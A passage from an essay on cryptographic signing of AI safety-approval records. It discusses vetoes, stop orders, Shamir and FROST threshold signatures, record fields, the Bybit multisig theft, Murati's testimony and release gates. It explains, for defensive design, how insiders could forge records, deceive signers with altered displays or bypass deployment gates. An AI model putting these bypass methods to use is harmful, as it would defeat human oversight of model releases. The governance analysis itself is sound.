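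A stall in signing is usually a nuisance that ends when the company replaces a key, whereas a forgery can mislead an inquiry. The chance of forgery is also somewhat overstated for old records whose hashes an auditor already holds. Someone with stolen keys could more easily forge an approval for a model that had never been approved.

The tiny probabilities of forgery depend heavily on thefts being independent, and the history of two-key systems gives good reason to doubt that they are. In three well-documented robberies, the thieves knew how many keys they needed and planned to get all of them. In the 1855 gold robbery, they copied both keys to the railway's safes. Pedersen recounts that one employee supplied a wax impression of the London key, and that the ringleader copied the other in Folkestone, where staff kept it in an unlocked cupboard. The robbers who took £26 million in gold from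 the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983 learned from an insider which two guards could open the vault, and threatened to burn them both. In 2004 a gang took hostage the relatives of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast who had keys to the vault, and the officials let the robbers in.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single event, such as a break-in at the company that manages the signing devices, exposes every key at once. The probability of forgery rises to about 0.10% under rule A, 0.22% under rule B and 0.11% under rule C. Rule A, which was almost 150 times safer than rule B, is now only about twice as safe. Adding a fourth or fifth signer would barely help, so a developer would do better to focus on keeping the existing keys apart.

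### A veto or a recorded dissent

Rule A gives the safety officer a veto. A company could instead let the chief executive and the director decide, but require the record to include the safety officer's signed opinion, even if she objects. Unlike a veto, a recorded dissent would preserve the present division of power at OpenAI, where the safety advisory group cannot block a decision.

A veto can prevent an accident, while a dissent mostly helps to explain one afterwards. If the safety officer had opposed the release in record 41 altogether and the chief executive had overruled her, her dissent would have helped the inquiry, but the two workers would still have been injured. A dissent may also put little pressure on the chief executive at the time, because hardly anyone outside the company will see it. If he has overruled several objections without an accident, he will probably find the next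 one easier to overrule.

Giving the safety officer a veto makes it less clear who is responsible for a release. If her signature is required, the chief executive can say afterwards that he relied on her. If he can go ahead over her written objection, the decision is clearly his. An advisory role also lets her be more candid. A safety officer with a veto who thinks a release is slightly too risky must either block it or sign, and if she signs, the record may not show her doubts. If she can only advise, she can put those doubts in writing without delaying the release.

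A veto also gives an impatient executive a strong motive to replace the person who holds it. The holder may be too cautious, because people would blame her for an accident after a release she had permitted, but few would blame her for the lost benefits of a model she had blocked. Delay can be unsafe too, since the new version may fix a dangerous flaw in the one customers already have.

A rule that includes a veto also needs a way to end a deadlock. Otherwise the dispute will continue until the officer gives in, the chief executive drops the release, or one of them leaves.

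Recorded dissent also has a drafting problem. If a record is invalid without the officer's opinion, she can block it by never giving one, which gives her a veto. But if her opinion is optional, the chief executive can avoid a dissent by not asking for it. The company could avoid both problems by setting a deadline. It would send her the final text, have an outside service timestamp the request, and give her five working days to answer. If she didn't answer by then, the others could sign, and the record would state that she had given no opinion.

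For the most dangerous models, the best arrangement is probably a safety officer's veto that the board can override. A record would be valid if all three offices signed it, or if the chief executive and a majority of the independent directors signed it and the text included the officer's objection and the directors' reasons for rejecting it. The chief executive could not overrule the officer alone or with one friendly director, and the officer could not block a release indefinitely. This only works if the directors don't owe their seats to the chief executive. For more routine releases, assembling a majority of the directors for every dispute would be slow, and a recorded dissent may be enough.

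### Why stopping should take fewer signatures

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a computer system refuse access unless somebody has given permission. They pointed out that a mistake in such a system tends to lock out someone who should have access, which people notice quickly. If a system instead admits everyone except those on a list, a mistake tends to let in someone who should have been excluded, possibly without anyone noticing.

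An approval system should block release by default, so that a model without a valid approval record stays unreleased. The product team will complain within hours if a missing signature wrongly holds up a release, but a mistaken release may go unnoticed until the model causes harm, for example by closing a valve at a chemical plant.

The same reasoning supports making it easier to stop a model than to release it. Suppose that after the accident all three offices had to sign an order withdrawing the model. The chief executive could keep it on sale by refusing. Even if everyone agreed, the earlier figures give a 14.3% chance that a lost key would delay the order.

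If any one office can sign a stop order, the chance that nobody has a usable key falls to *l*³, or 0.0125%. But a thief then needs only one key to halt a product, and the chance that he has at least one is 1 − (1 − *t*)³, or 5.9%. A company can accept a much higher risk of false stops than of false approvals, because it can reverse a false stop and lose only some sales and goodwill. A false approval can lead to an injury or the publication of a model's weights, which the company cannot undo.

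Under NIST's guidance on dual authorization, according to the text on myctrl.tools, organisations should consider the risk of requiring two people's approval when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. A safety officer who learns at midnight that a model is closing valves shouldn't have to find a director before acting.

Stopping a model can do harm too. A hospital may depend on it, and a plant that loses it in the middle of an operation could be in more danger than one that keeps it for another hour. The power to stop a model could also become, in effect, a veto over releases. A safety officer who loses the argument over a release could sign a stop order the next day, and another when the first expires.

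Time limits would deal with most of this. One signature could suspend a model, or only the dangerous use of it, for 72 hours. A longer suspension would need a signature from a second office, and nobody could reimpose an expired suspension without new evidence. The chief executive and the director could still let the suspension lapse by doing nothing, but they would have to explain why they had ignored a signed and dated warning from the safety officer.

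Changes to conditions should follow the same pattern. The safety officer could add the confirmation step to record 41 on her own for a few days, but removing it would require every signature the original approval needed.

The quorum rule also needs protection from the people it restrains. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that whether someone can reach a file depends on his present permissions, whether he can change them, and whether he can change who is allowed to change them. If the chief executive can replace rule A with rule B by sending a memo, he needs only one other signature to approve a release, whatever rule A requires.

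Changing the quorum rule should therefore take at least as many signatures as an approval does under the existing rule. But under rule A, this requirement would let the safety officer block any attempt to remove her veto. The full board may want to keep the power to change the rule by a recorded vote, with notice to all the signers and to whoever holds the outside copies before the change takes effect. Each record should also identify the version of the rule it was signed under, so that nobody can defend a March approval with a rule adopted in August.

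## How several people can sign one record

Several people can prove they approved a record in two ways. Each can sign with a separate key, which leaves several signatures on the record, or they can hold shares of one key and produce a single signature together. A joint signature shows that enough people approved, but usually not which people. For record 41, investigators would want to know whether the safety officer was one of them.

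### Separate signatures

Separate signatures are the simplest kind of multisignature. They need only a private key for each signer, the company's key list and the quorum rule. For record 41 the steps are:

1. The safety officer, the chief executive and the director settle the final text, which names all three as signers.
2. Each signer signs the hash of that text with a separate private key.
3. The records system stores the text with the three signatures.
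4. A reader checks each signature against the key list, and then checks whether the valid signatures satisfy the quorum rule.

If someone shows the director a different text from the one the safety officer signed, the two signatures will cover different hashes, and at least one will fail in step 4.

The names in step 1 prevent a signer from approving a record and then having her signature left out. *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, 2001) has each signer sign the message together with the list of co-signers. Without that list, a clerk who collects the signatures can choose which ones to keep, and a signer who wants to avoid responsibility can ask the clerk to include hers only if the record would be invalid without it. If any two of the three offices were enough, the director could approve record 41 this way and be left off it once the other two had signed. When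 the signed text names the director, a copy without the director's signature is invalid. But if a named signer falls ill, the others have to sign a new version that names the substitute.

Separate signatures work with almost any quorum rule, because whoever reads the record applies the rule after checking the signatures. Micali and colleagues give the example of a rule that accepts either the chief executive or three senior vice presidents. A company can change such a rule without issuing new keys. Leaving the rule to the reader is also the method's main weakness, because a program can check every signature correctly, then apply the wrong rule and accept a record that only one person signed.

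Many Bitcoin wallets require several signatures for a payment, and the network rejects a payment that has too few. No outside system automatically stops an AI developer's staff from releasing a model on a record that is missing signatures.

### Splitting a key into shares

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a way to create the shares that split knowledge requires, so that any *k* of them can recover the key. When *k* is 2, the method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

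Suppose the secret key is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and gets the line *f(x)* = 5 + 3*x*, whose value at zero is the secret. The safety officer receives *f*(1) = 8, the chief executive *f*(2) = 11 and the director *f*(3) = 14.

The safety officer and the director can recover the secret together. Their line rises from 8 to 14 in two steps, or 3 per step, so the secret, which is the line's value at zero, is 8 − 3 = 5. The chief executive learns nothing about the secret from his 11 alone, because every possible secret fits exactly one line through his point. For example, a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 5, and a secret of 11 would mean a slope of 0. To require three shares instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line. Real keys work the same way, with numbers of more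 than 70 digits.

Shamir applied the method to a company that digitally signs its cheques. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. The company's signing device rebuilds the key from any three cards, signs the cheque and destroys the key. An unfaithful executive would need two accomplices to forge a signature. Shamir added that the device needs no protection against inspection, because it contains no secret.

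That is true only when no cheque is being signed. Someone who alters the device can make it save the key the next time three executives insert their cards. That person can then sign alone for as long as the company uses the key, and the signatures will be indistinguishable from genuine ones. At an AI developer, the person who maintains such a device may well be the chief executive's administrator. The dealer who created the shares poses a similar risk because he knew the key from the start. Secret sharing is therefore better suited to backing up a key than to everyday signing.

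A threshold scheme can give some signers more weight than others. Shamir proposed giving a company's president three shares, each vice president two and each other executive one, with three needed to sign, so that the president could sign alone. An AI developer could likewise give its safety officer two shares and the chief executive and the director one each. If a signature took three shares, it would always require the safety officer and at least one of the other two.

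### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures let several people sign without ever assembling the full key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one of the best-known methods. The method produces Schnorr signatures, a family that includes Ed25519.

An ordinary Schnorr signer has a private key *s* and a public key *S* = *sB*, where *B* is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. To sign record *m*, the signer's device picks a nonce *r*, a random number for one use only, and computes:

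- *R* = *rB*
- *c* = *H(R, S, m)*
- *z* = *r* + *cs*

The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*), and it is valid if *zB* = *R* + *cS*. Calculating *z* uses the private key only in addition and multiplication by a known number, so several people can each compute a part of *z* and add the parts.

First they need shares of a key that none of them knows. Connolly and colleagues leave the choice of method open and describe only a version with a trusted dealer, who must delete the key afterwards. The open-source library *frost-core 3.0.0* includes distributed key generation, which needs no dealer:

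1. Each holder picks a random secret and divides it into shares, as Shamir's dealer would.
2. Each holder sends one share to every other holder and broadcasts public values, called commitments, that let the recipients check their shares.
3. Each holder adds up the shares received, including the one they kept for themselves. The total is that person's share of the group's private key.

The group's private key is the sum of the original secrets, and nobody ever computes it. The holders can calculate the public key from the commitments. They need a secure broadcast channel, because otherwise a dishonest holder could send different commitments to different people.

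When a record is ready, the signing takes two rounds. A coordinator, who needs no secret information, passes the messages between the signers.

1. In the first round, each signer picks two fresh nonces, *dᵢ* and *eᵢ*, and sends commitments to them to the coordinator.
2. In the second round, the coordinator sends every signer the record and all the commitments. Each signer computes *zᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *ρᵢeᵢ* + *λᵢsᵢc*, returns the result and deletes the nonces. Here *sᵢ* is the signer's share of the key and *λᵢ* is the multiplier that recovering a shared secret would require. The number *ρᵢ* is a hash that ties the answer to this record and these commitments, so that an attacker cannot combine pieces from different signings.
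3. The coordinator adds the answers to get *z* and checks the finished signature (*R*, *z*) against the group's public key.

The small example modulo 17 shows why this works. The safety officer multiplies her share, 8, by 10 to get 80, which leaves 12. The director multiplies his share, 14, by 8 to get 112, which leaves 10. These add up to 22, which leaves the secret, 5. If *c* is 4 and, for simplicity, each signer has one nonce, 6 for her and 9 for the director, then she sends 6 + 12 × 4 = 54, which leaves 3, and the director sends 9 + 10 × 4 = 49, which leaves 15. The coordinator adds 3 and 15 to get 18, which leaves 1. A single signer with the whole key and a nonce of 15, the sum of the two nonces, would have computed 15 + 5 × 4 = 35, which also leaves 1. Nobody had to calculate the secret, and the nonces kept the coordinator from working out either share.

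If a signer uses the same nonces twice, other participants may be able to recover the key. A company should therefore never restore a signing device from a backup made between the two rounds, because the device could then reuse its nonces.

One uncooperative signer can also make the signing fail. The coordinator can identify a signer who sends a malformed answer, but the protocol cannot identify one who doesn't reply. A dishonest coordinator cannot forge a signature, but he chooses the participants and sends them the text, so the safety officer's device has to show her the full record before she approves it. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they receive, because otherwise they may end up signing anything the coordinator sends.

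### What a joint signature proves about its signers

If the chief executive and the director had signed in the safety officer's place, their multipliers would have been 3 and 15. With nonces of 4 and 11, they would have sent 0 and 1, and the finished signature would again have been 1. So an investigator who has only the signature can't tell which pair made it.

How much this matters depends on the quorum rule. The table covers only cases where nobody stole a key or ever held the whole group key.

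| Quorum rule | Separate signatures show | One threshold signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| A: all three offices | The safety officer, the chief executive and the director all signed | The same |
| B: any two of three offices | Which two signed | Two signed, but not which two |
| C: one of two keyholders from each office | Which person signed for each office | Each office took part, but not which keyholder signed |

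Under rule A, the usual objection to threshold signatures does not apply, because the record could not exist without the safety officer's share. Under rule B it does apply, because the chief executive and the director could sign without her and let everyone assume that she had agreed. For rule C, a company could split the key into three shares and give both keyholders in each office the same one. Nobody could then tell from the signing messages whether the safety officer or her deputy had signed.

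With a threshold signature, writing the signers' names into the text before signing it does not prove who signed, because the signers can write down somebody else's name, as Micali and colleagues show. Under rule B, the chief executive and the director could produce a valid record that names the safety officer and the director. The reader could be sure that at least one of the two named people had signed, but not which one. A list of names works with separate signatures because everyone on it has to sign.

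The coordinator could also keep a log of each signer's answer, but the log would be on a company server, where an administrator could delete it. Connolly and colleagues describe checking individual answers as a way to find a participant who spoils a signature, not as lasting proof of who signed. If each signer added a personal signature to make the log reliable, the company would be collecting separate signatures after all.

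Anonymity can also affect how people behave. Micali and colleagues warn that senior officers would be more likely to enrich themselves, for example by signing away company assets, if their anonymity were mathematically guaranteed. In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, Boneh and Komlo describe a bank where three of five executives must authorise a transfer. If the transfer is fraudulent, the bank will want to know which three executives signed. Safety approvals raise the same problem, though a developer may not learn that an approval was reckless until someone gets hurt, whereas a bank usually discovers missing money.

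### Joint signatures that identify the signers

Cryptographers have also designed joint signatures that are compact and still show who signed. Micali and colleagues define an accountable-subgroup multisignature, which any subgroup can produce and which lets anyone verify who was in the subgroup and that each member endorsed the message. Their version is as long as one Schnorr signature, however many people sign. Signing takes three rounds of communication, and checking the result takes only slightly longer than checking a single signature.

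Signers must create their keys more carefully under this design than with separate signatures. Suppose a simple scheme checks joint signatures against the sum of the signers' public keys. The safety officer publishes her key *P*. The chief executive generates a key pair with public key *X*, but announces *X* − *P* as his public key. The sum is now *X*, and he knows the matching private key, so he can sign for both of them. Micali and colleagues prevent this by having all potential signers generate their keys in a joint procedure at the start. A developer that appointed a new safety officer would presumably have to repeat that procedure, whereas with separate signatures it would only add her public key to the list.

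In 2022, Boneh and Komlo proposed a compromise between anonymity and accountability. The public can check that enough people signed but can't see who they were or how many the rule required. Someone with a secret tracing key can identify them. In outline, the signers make a signature that identifies them, then encrypt it so that only the tracing key can decrypt it. They attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted text contains a valid signature without revealing it.

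A developer could use this to publish proof that its safety approvals were properly signed without exposing its safety staff to harassment. Someone outside management would need to hold the tracing key. If the chief executive's staff held it, they could destroy it after the accident, and the signature on record 41 could never be traced. An outside auditor could hold the key, or several people could hold shares of it.

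Later work has criticised this reliance on the tracer. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* objects that nothing restrains the person who traces signatures, and proposes involving witnesses. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) objects that the original design is centralised. With three signers, the company can get much the same privacy more simply by publishing only the hash of the signed record and giving the auditor the record with its separate signatures.

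### Standards and post-quantum versions

Threshold signing is less mature than ordinary signing. The FROST specification is an informational document from a research group, not an internet standard, and NIST's notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been in draft since August 2022. FROST is also not secure against quantum computers. Four of its five specified versions use elliptic curves of roughly 256 bits, and Valsorda doubts that curves of that size are secure.

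NIST began a broader effort in January 2026 with *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), which invited cryptographers to submit threshold schemes with specifications, open-source code and test results. The call is meant to build a public collection of reference material. The results will inform NIST's later recommendations, but the call is not a competition to choose a standard. Under the original timetable, complete submissions were due on 19 October and a first report was expected in about 2027.

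By mid-October, teams had presented 60 preliminary plans in three rounds, but in November NIST had still not confirmed a deadline for the full submissions. Three of the plans, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, are for threshold versions of ML-DSA, the post-quantum standard that Valsorda recommends. The Mithril and TALUS teams say patents may apply to their schemes. Other plans cover threshold versions of Falcon, hash-based signatures and HAWK, the scheme that Anthropic's attack weakened in July.

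ML-DSA is harder to divide among several signers than Schnorr. Its private key consists of small numbers, and Shamir's multipliers can turn small shares into large ones. An ML-DSA signer must also discard any attempted signature that would leak information about the key, then try again. Several signers must do this together without revealing the discarded attempts. Mithril addresses the first problem with secret sharing that keeps the shares short, according to the title of the talk listed in PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*.

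A developer would lose little by waiting for these schemes. Brandão and Peralta require a threshold version of a NIST signature to pass the ordinary check for that signature, so a company could start with ordinary ML-DSA and later introduce a threshold key without replacing the software that checks signatures. Using a threshold version of a quantum-vulnerable signature now is riskier, because NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035, when records signed in 2026 could still matter in court. This will cover threshold versions too, unless a company combines them with a post-quantum scheme.

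### Choosing a method for approval records

Separate signatures look like the better choice for approval records. The main technical advantage of joint signatures is that they are compact, which hardly matters with three signers. An ML-DSA signature is 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes, depending on the security level, so three need less than 14 kilobytes. That might be a burden on a blockchain with thousands of transactions an hour, but a developer approves perhaps a few dozen models and changes a year.

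Separate signatures are also available now in post-quantum form, and the signers can use different algorithms. The safety officer could sign with ML-DSA and the director with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions. Under rule A, an attacker who broke one of the algorithms could not forge a complete record.

The best argument for threshold signing is that it builds the quorum rule into the key. If people sign separately, a careless programmer can write a check that accepts one signature where the rule requires three. Two people cannot produce a valid signature with a threshold key that needs three, even if the check is badly written. The person checking also needs only one public key, which can stay the same when a director leaves and the remaining holders renew their shares. FROST signatures pass the ordinary Ed25519 check, so a company could use them with equipment not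 designed for joint signing.

This advantage is limited inside the developer, because an administrator who can change the quorum rule in the checking software can probably replace the group's public key there too. It is greater at a customer's chemical plant, where the developer's staff do not control the equipment. If a device there relied on separate signatures to check a model before loading it, it would have to follow every change in the developer's key list. An out-of-date list could make it reject a valid approval or accept a former employee's key.

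A developer could therefore use both methods. The three offices would sign the approval record separately, and the holders of a threshold key would sign the model files that customers receive. Those holders could be interchangeable engineers, because they would only be confirming that the approval record was complete. Investigators looking into record 41 could then read the names on the approval itself, and it would matter much less which engineers had signed the files.

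## What the signed record must say and what should depend on it

Three valid signatures protect only the text the three people signed. Suppose record 41 read only, "We approve the new model for release, subject to the safety officer's conditions." All three could have signed that honestly in March, and in September the chief executive could still choose which model and which conditions it referred to, without forging anything.

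### Record 41, field by field

A better version of record 41 would leave less to argue about afterwards.

| Field | Entry in record 41 | Falsification it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 41 | Deleting the record, which leaves a gap between 40 and 42, or presenting two different records as number 41 |
| Previous record's hash | *h₄₀* | Replacing record 40 or inserting another record before 41 |
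| Permission | Release to business customers | Stretching the approval to cover some other use |
| Model version | Hashes of the weights and of the settings that ship with them | Passing off a later or untested model as the approved one |
| Evaluation reports | Title and hash of each report, including tests that the team stopped early | Rewriting a test report after the accident |
| Conditions | A person must confirm each command before the model sends it to industrial equipment | Removing, adding or softening a condition |
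| Dissents | "None", or the objection in full | Claiming that everyone agreed, or that someone had objected |
| Signers | Name, office and what each person checked | Claiming to have signed in a different role or to have checked something else |
| Policy version | Hashes of the safety policy and quorum rule in force on 3 March | Defending the approval with a rule adopted later |

The signed record should include a hash of the model's weights to show which file the signers approved, because a company can update a model several times under one name. Hashing is practical even for very large models. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a computer that reads two gigabytes a second can hash in about 17 minutes. But companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed file has a different hash from the one the safety team tested. The record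 should then list both hashes and the tests that were repeated on the compressed version.

A report's hash can reveal that the report was later changed, but not that another report was left out. If the safety team ran six tests and the record lists only five, every hash will still match. The team could guard against this by signing its test plan before testing starts and citing the plan's hash in the record. A reader would then notice that the sixth test has no report.

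Conditions belong in the signed text. If record 41 only mentions a memo by its title, the chief executive can replace the memo with a different one. A good condition also specifies who has to enforce it. The condition in record 41 leaves open whether the developer must build the confirmation step so that customers can't disable it, or can just recommend the step in the manual. After the accident, the safety officer and the chief executive would probably disagree about that.

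The previous record's hash gives more protection in the signed text than in a separate log, which an administrator can recompute. If record 42 contains the hash of record 41, the signers of record 42 have signed that hash too. If the company approves 30 more records between March and September, anyone who then replaces record 41 must get new signatures on all 30. That means 90 signatures if each record needs three, and some of the signers may have left. The newest record has the least protection. On 4 March, before record 42 exists, someone could delete record 41 without leaving a gap, unless an outside copy already exists.

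The company should also keep the record as plain text. Some document formats can contain code or load outside material when opened, so a file can look different later even if its hash hasn't changed.

### What each signer vouches for

A signature proves assent to a text and not its truth, so the wording has to show what each signer actually checked. If all three people sign under the word "approved", each can later claim to have relied on the other two. Record 41 could instead include a statement from each:

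- **Safety officer:** "I read all six test reports in full. I did not check whether customers can switch off the confirmation step."
- **Chief executive:** "I read the two-page summary and accept the remaining risk."
- **Director:** "I compared these conditions with the ones the safety officer described to the board. I did not read the test reports."

Anyone who reads these together before the release can see that nobody has checked whether customers can switch off the confirmation step. In this case, noticing that gap would have been more useful than any evidence an inquiry later got from the record, because the developer could have fixed the problem before the accident.

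Specific statements are also easier to disprove than "I approve," which can hardly be false. If a safety officer signs "I read all six test reports," a log showing that she opened only two would count against her. Company lawyers will see this risk and may draft narrow, identical statements for every release, but even a narrow statement shows how little the signer checked.

Directors depend on management for most of what they know. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that the board had little confidence that the information it received allowed it to make informed decisions, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. A director in that position can truthfully sign only a statement that management gave the board a certain account. To vouch for more, the director would need direct access to the safety officer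 and the test reports.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit required at least three people to approve payments from the wallet, and three people approved this one. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the attackers got the approvers' signatures.

Bybit was moving funds from a "cold" wallet, meant for secure storage, to one for more frequent use, as The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* describes. The signers worked through a web page run by Safe, which makes software for wallets with several signers. Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group, had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page's code. The theft then went as follows:

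1. The altered code checked whether it was dealing with one of Bybit's signers. For everyone else, the page worked normally.
2. When a Bybit signer approved the transfer, the code saved a copy of it and sent a different instruction for signature.
3. Once it had the signature, the code put the original transfer back beside it and passed both on, so the next signer also saw a routine payment.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, also said that the page displayed a legitimate transaction while the malicious data went to the signing device, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. The devices may have shown some of that data, but Rivas and colleagues point out that people can't easily read it in that form. They conclude that the signers trusted the page and did not carefully check what they were signing.

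The instruction resembled a transfer of zero tokens, but it overwrote the stored address of the program that controlled the wallet and gave control to a program written by the attackers. The three signers had therefore approved the removal of the rule that required three signers. One visible code had changed from 0 to 1, but Bybit had legitimately used the same code in January, so even a careful signer might have let it pass.

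All three signatures were genuine, and requiring five would have made no difference if all five signers had relied on the same page. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that requiring several signatures no longer guarantees security if an attacker can manipulate what the signers see.

Signers at an AI developer would have some advantages over Bybit's. They would read ordinary English, and a director is more likely to notice a missing condition than a changed digit. They might also have time to correct a false record, whereas Bybit lost the money almost at once. But the attack would be easier in one respect, because the chief executive's administrator already runs the records system, while Lazarus had to break into another company first. The administrator could show the safety officer the conditional text, send her device the hash of the unconditional one, and get back a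 genuine signature.

### Separate displays and checks

To prevent this, each signer's device should display the full text and compute the hash from what it displays, never signing a hash supplied by the records system. Rivas and colleagues note that signing devices with a readable display can protect people even when an attacker fully controls their laptops. Most such devices have screens far too small for a ten-page approval, so a developer might give each signer a tablet used only for signing. Someone other than the administrator would have to look after the tablets.

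The signers should then compare all 64 characters of their hashes in person or by phone, perhaps by scanning a code from each other's screens. Comparing only the first few is unsafe if the person who prepares the text wants to deceive them. He can write one version with the condition and one without, and keep adding spaces to both until the two hashes begin the same way. Matching eight characters, or 32 bits, takes roughly 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts, which a laptop can make in under a second. Matching 16 takes about 2³², or four billion, which is still feasible.

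Each device should also check the signatures already on the record before its owner adds another. Bybit's later signers received the original transfer with a signature that didn't match it. Safe's server had accepted the mismatch, though Safe has since added a check. A separate program on the second signer's computer could have caught the mismatch.

QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline* suggests that independent software for decoding the transaction would have revealed the change to the wallet's program. The equivalent for an approval record is a program that compares the final text with the safety officer's own draft and marks every difference. Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks transactions against fixed policies. A developer's version could block record 41 from being sent for signature if the record lacked a condition in the safety team's files. This check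 would be useless if the administrator could edit those files as well.

### An exemption by word of mouth

Careful signing doesn't help when someone persuades the company that a model needs no review. Mira Murati described such an attempt in a video deposition shown on 6 May 2026 to the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that, according to Murati, Altman said the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

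Musk's lawyers cited Murati's testimony when they cross-examined Altman the following week (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). Altman said he disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). When a lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). He also said that he wasn't aware of some specific accusations and that there had been "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). None of these answers deals with what the lawyers had said about the model.

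Murati now runs a competing company, which is some reason for caution. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she testified she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, so she doesn't seem to have been building a case for his removal.

The trial did not settle who was right because the jury found, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Basic facts remain unclear. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely telling others that it needed none (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati said that the model she was discussing did go through the board. If they meant the same model, they disagree about whether the review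 took place, which a numbered record of the board's decision could have shown.

By Murati's account, the only basis for the exemption was Altman's report of what the lawyers had said, and the review went ahead because she asked them. Nobody forged a record in this case, but a busier or more trusting officer might have let the model through without checking.

An exemption therefore needs its own signed record, in the same numbered series as the approvals. It should identify the model by its hash, cite the rule that is said to exempt it and give the reasons. The lawyer who gave the advice should sign it, so that an executive who wants the release can't speak for the lawyer. If lawyers object that their advice is confidential, the record could state their conclusion and leave out the analysis.

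An exemption should also need at least as many signatures as an approval. If a lawyer and the chief executive could exempt a model by themselves, an executive who expected the safety officer to refuse to sign would ask for an exemption instead.

### Making release depend on the record

A release gate is a program that blocks a model from going into service without a valid record. With a gate, catching a missing review would not depend on someone like Murati noticing it. Software companies already use most of a gate's parts.

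In-toto is an open-source framework for tracking how people make and distribute software. The owner of a project signs a list of the required steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A program then checks that the files leaving one step are the same ones that entered the next. For an AI model, this could prove that the file on sale is the one the safety team tested.

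SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how far to trust a statement about where software came from. At its first build level, the statement only has to exist. At the second, the service that builds the software must sign the statement. At the third, the service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the build jobs. Model testing needs similar protection, because an engineer eager to ship should not be able to sign on the test system's behalf.

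Binary authorisation puts such statements to use. Google's cloud service of that name can refuse to start a packaged program unless the required parties have signed its hash. An AI developer could combine these ideas in a gate like this:

1. The test system signs its results together with the model's hash.
2. The three offices sign an approval record that contains the same hash.
3. Before loading the model, a server hashes the files and settings and looks for a matching record.
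4. The server checks the signatures against the key list and the quorum rule, and checks that the record permits this use.
5. If any check fails, the server does not load the model.

A gate would also give the chief executive a reason to leave record 41 alone. If he deleted it while the model was on sale, the product would stop working the next time a server restarted.

The gate could enforce some conditions too. For record 41, the server could check that the confirmation step was on before letting the model send each command. This would have prevented the accident if the model ran on the developer's servers, but not if the chemical plant ran its own copy with the check removed.

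Software attestation only partly carries over to safety approvals, because it mostly deals with facts, such as which source code produced a file, while a safety approval also contains a judgement about risk. The gate can check that the right people signed that judgement, but not whether the record is true.

### Ways around the gate

Every gate needs an override, because the company may have to replace a faulty model at night when it can't reach the signers. Google's service has a "breakglass" option, which starts a program despite the policy and logs the event. An administrator at an AI developer could misuse an option like this, switch the gate off, or copy the model to a server without one. An override should therefore need two people, expire within a day or so, and automatically notify an outside auditor. To catch models that never went through the gate, someone outside engineering could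 compare a daily list of all running models with the approval records. This is difficult because the administrator may also control the machines that produce the list.

Internal use is harder to control than release. A gate on the servers that customers use does not cover research machines, where a training run saves many intermediate copies of a model and researchers make more variants every day. Each copy has its own hash, and collecting three signatures for each would halt research. One record could instead cover every copy from a named training run, for a named team, until a set date. People could stretch this broader permission more easily, but they would still need a new record before the whole company could use the model.

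A partner company can also release a model before the developer has reviewed it, as Microsoft did when it used GPT-4 in Bing in India. TechCrunch reports that Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that this model did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. A developer should apply the gate before it gives a model to a partner, and its contract should require the partner to run the same checks.

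The easiest way to avoid an approval requirement may be to decide that a change doesn't need approval, or never to ask. Even a change that leaves a model's weights alone can make it much more dangerous, such as connecting a chat model to industrial controls. The 2022 launch of ChatGPT shows how much can depend on what a company counts as a major decision. Altman did not inform the board of the decision to launch it, according to TechCrunch. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times). A rule requiring the board to approve "major releases" might not have covered the launch, because OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a research preview.

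A safer rule would list the changes that can go ahead without approval and require a record for everything else. The list could include correcting a spelling mistake in a help page, but not giving a model a new tool. In doubtful cases, the person who decides that a change is exempt would sign a short record of the decision.

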